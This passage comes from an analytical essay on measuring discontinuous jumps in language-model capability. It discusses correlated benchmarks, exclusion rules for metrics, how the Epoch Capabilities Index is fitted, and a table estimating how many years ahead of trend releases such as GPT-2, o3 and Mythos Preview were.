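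The problem is worse with a lower threshold for the size of a jump. If one record in ten were a year early, fifty independent metrics would almost certainly include at least one such record. At the 1.4% rate for large jumps, requiring at least three out of fifty instead of one would cut the chance that a release counts as a discontinuity from 51% to 3%.

### Benchmarks that move together

Language models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 across categories. The ECI and METR's time horizons are also correlated. In their 2025 work on combining benchmarks, Ho and colleagues found that capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm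 of the time horizon. Epoch AI's finding of faster progress on three of four metrics is therefore weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

The table shows how different amounts of duplication affect how many metrics jump, out of fifty that each have a 1.4% chance of jumping.

| The fifty metrics | At least one jumps | At least three jump | Average number of jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
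| All independent | 51% | 3% | 0.7 |
| Ten groups of five exact copies | 13% | 13% | 0.7 |
| Fifty exact copies | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.7 |

When metrics overlap, a search is less likely to find a jump by chance, so the 51% figure is too high. But a single jump can then show up in several metrics. If the metrics form ten groups of five that move together, requiring three jumps provides no more protection than requiring one, because a jump in any group counts as five.

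Nobody knows how many independent quantities the benchmarks measure. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one general component accounts for about half the variation in scores. A weaker second component distinguishes models that are good at multi-step computer tasks but poor at vision and mathematics, a pattern typical of Claude. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three underlying abilities with another that found only one.

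Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives two possible explanations for the overlap. There may be a single underlying ability, in which case jumps on many benchmarks are one jump seen many times. Or companies may work on each domain separately and release all the improvements together, in which case the jumps have separate causes.

Correlated scores don't prove that jumps will coincide. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark because newer ones are better. Two metrics can even rise together for centuries before one jumps alone. Grace notes that the record speed for carrying a weapon across the Atlantic followed the record for passengers until 1957, when the first intercontinental missile raised only the weapons record. That jump was worth 500 years of prior progress, and anyone who had dropped one of the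 two metrics as a duplicate might have missed it.

### What AI Impacts leaves out

AI Impacts excludes three kinds of metric because they are likely to contain jumps for uninteresting reasons. The first is obscure metrics constructed to contain a jump. The second is metrics far from anything people care about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. The third is metrics very close to one already known to jump. AI Impacts gives the example of an explosive's power per gram divided by the number of people needed to set off the bomb.

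It did keep some closely related metrics, which is one reason its 88 discontinuities came from only 63 events. For language models, the natural event to count is a release, so a model that jumps on six benchmarks still counts as one discontinuous release.

We can apply these exclusions to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a launch announcement from November 2026. OpenAI chose which results to present, including scores on these eight benchmarks:

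- Agents' Last Exam, GDPval v2, Harvey LAB-AA and AA-AnalystAgent, which test professional work.
- Terminal-Bench-Science and the Vals Science Index, which test scientific work.
- FrontierCode 2.0, which tests programming.
- LifeVal, which tests everyday tasks.

GDPval v2 and LifeVal are OpenAI's own tests. Nothing suggests that OpenAI designed them to produce a jump, but it controlled the tasks and the decision to publish. A cautious researcher would set them aside until someone else had run them. The exclusion for metrics nobody cares about removes none of the eight, since people pay for most of this work.

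Near-copies are harder to identify. The two science benchmarks may measure much the same ability, and so may the tests of professional work. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks* suggests checking whether the same models do well and badly on both benchmarks in a pair. OpenAI also reports many scores alongside their cost. Cost matters to customers, but also counting each score divided by its cost would turn eight metrics into sixteen, much as in the bomb example.

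After these exclusions, perhaps three separate areas remain: professional work, science and programming. But the announcement includes too few earlier scores to calculate years of progress for any of them. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra had eleven weeks earlier. That score would be at least a year ahead of the previous trend only if the record had been rising by no more than 4.3 points a year.

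Astra's score is also hard to compare with that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks while Fable's covered only 113, and that the models ran at different reasoning settings.

The exclusions also can't correct for results that a developer never published. If OpenAI had tested fifty independent benchmarks and published only the best eight, the chance of at least one large jump would be 51%, not the 11% for eight tests. The calculation depends on the number of tests run, which outsiders usually don't know.

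### How a combined index is built

If we already knew a benchmark's difficulty D and slope α, we could run the ECI's formula backwards and turn any score s, written as a fraction, into a capability C:

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A score of 72% on ARC-AGI implies a capability of about 150, and so does a score of 59% on WeirdML. If a model scored 72% on both, WeirdML would imply a capability of 157, and the index's estimate would fall between the two values.

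The fitting program has to estimate D and α along with C. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models share benchmarks with each of them. The program starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and minimises the squared prediction errors, with a small penalty for extreme values.

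The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its current method calculates a range of plausible values for every other model and reports the average with a 90% interval.

An index avoids the need to count jumps, but duplicate benchmarks still affect it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. The choice of tests also matters. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that in September 2026, on a different index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61, then by 57 to 55, and then tied it at 53, all within about a week. Artificial Analysis had revised the set of tests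 twice in that time, while the models stayed the same.

A combined index can also give false alarms. Ho and colleagues generated artificial data in which progress never sped up, and their method still detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average.

#### How it can hide a jump

Suppose an index combines ten equally difficult benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.15, and the trend predicts a capability of 150. A new model performs at 150 on nine benchmarks and at 160 on the tenth. If the trend rises 14 points a year, the model is almost nine months ahead on the tenth benchmark. But by our calculation, the single capability score that best fits all ten results is about 150.8, which is only three weeks ahead of the trend.

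If the index has no benchmark for the ability, it can't show the jump. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks, re-estimated the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes, and recalculated each model's capability from its cybersecurity scores alone. Similar indexes for mathematics and programming use subsets of the general index's benchmarks. Epoch AI scales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can show a single jump but not whether one domain has progressed faster over several years.

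The general index could therefore barely reflect Claude Mythos Preview's seven-month lead in cybersecurity. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the model also far exceeded the UK AI Security Institute's trend, in which cyber capabilities double every 4.7 months. But Epoch AI's cybersecurity index includes several of the institute's tests, so the two findings may partly reflect the same jump.

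Someone worried about a particular danger should name that domain before the release and follow it separately.

### The results so far

The table lists results for the main releases from earlier sections. It treats o1-preview and o1 as one release because OpenAI announced them together. The main figure usually comes from the first calculation for that metric, and the range covers other earlier records, curves and versions of the score. The range leaves out error bars, rates known only in hindsight and curves that earlier data had ruled out.

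A series is "thin" if the calculation used fewer than three earlier records, or if those records spanned less than a year. Epoch AI calculated the cybersecurity figure. We calculated the other main figures from published scores and trends, and some of the ranges for Mythos Preview include other analysts' estimates.

| Release | Metric | Years early | Range | Earlier series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
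| GPT-2 | Penn Treebank perplexity | 0.9 | 0.3 to 15.4 | fuller |
| GPT-2 | WikiText-2 perplexity | 10.8 | 1.3 to 16 | thin |
| GPT-2 | WikiText-103 perplexity | 0.3 | none calculated | thin |
| GPT-3 | Penn Treebank perplexity | 0.3 | −0.7 to 3.0 | fuller |
| GPT-3 | LAMBADA accuracy | 1.5 | 1.5 to 3.6 | thin |
| GPT-4 | METR time horizon | 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.8 | fuller |
| GPT-4 | MMLU | 0.4 | 0.1 to 2.7 | fuller |
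| o1-preview | ECI | 1.7 | 0.3 to 1.7 | fuller |
| o1 | AIME | at least 7.8 on a straight line | 0.8 to 17.3 | thin |
| o1-preview and o1 | ARC-AGI-1, language models | 0.9 | 0.9 to 3.1 | fuller |
| o3 preview | FrontierMath | at least 19 on a straight line | 1 to 230 | thin |
| o3 preview | ARC-AGI-1, language models | 55 | 0.9 to 65 | thin |
| o3 preview | ARC-AGI-1, all systems | 2.4 | no record to 3.9 | fuller |
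| Mythos Preview | ECI, all companies | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | fuller |
| Mythos Preview | ECI, Claude models | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | fuller |
| Mythos Preview | Cybersecurity | 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.6 | fuller |
| GPT-6 Astra | ECI | 0.1 | 0.0 to 0.3 | fuller |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-2 | −0.1 | none calculated | thin |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.7 | thin |

The table omits most metrics on which a release set no record, such as HellaSwag for GPT-3, so it makes jumps look more common than they were. It also omits metrics with too little earlier data for a main figure, such as the bar exam for GPT-4.

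By the main figures, eight of the 19 results exceed one year of prior progress, and three exceed ten years. All three have few earlier data points.

| Earlier series | Results | More than one year | More than ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Thin | 8 | 5 | 3 |

Some rows are near-duplicates. The two ARC-AGI-1 rows for o3 use the same score, and Mythos Preview's two ECI rows compare the same model with two series. If we count releases instead of rows, five of the seven have at least one result above one year, but only GPT-4, the o1 models and o3 have a result above one year from a fuller series.

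Even those three results are uncertain, because their ranges extend below one year or, for o3, include the possibility that it set no record. Only GPT-2's result on WikiText-2 and GPT-3's on LAMBADA stay above one year throughout their ranges, and both are measured against few earlier results.
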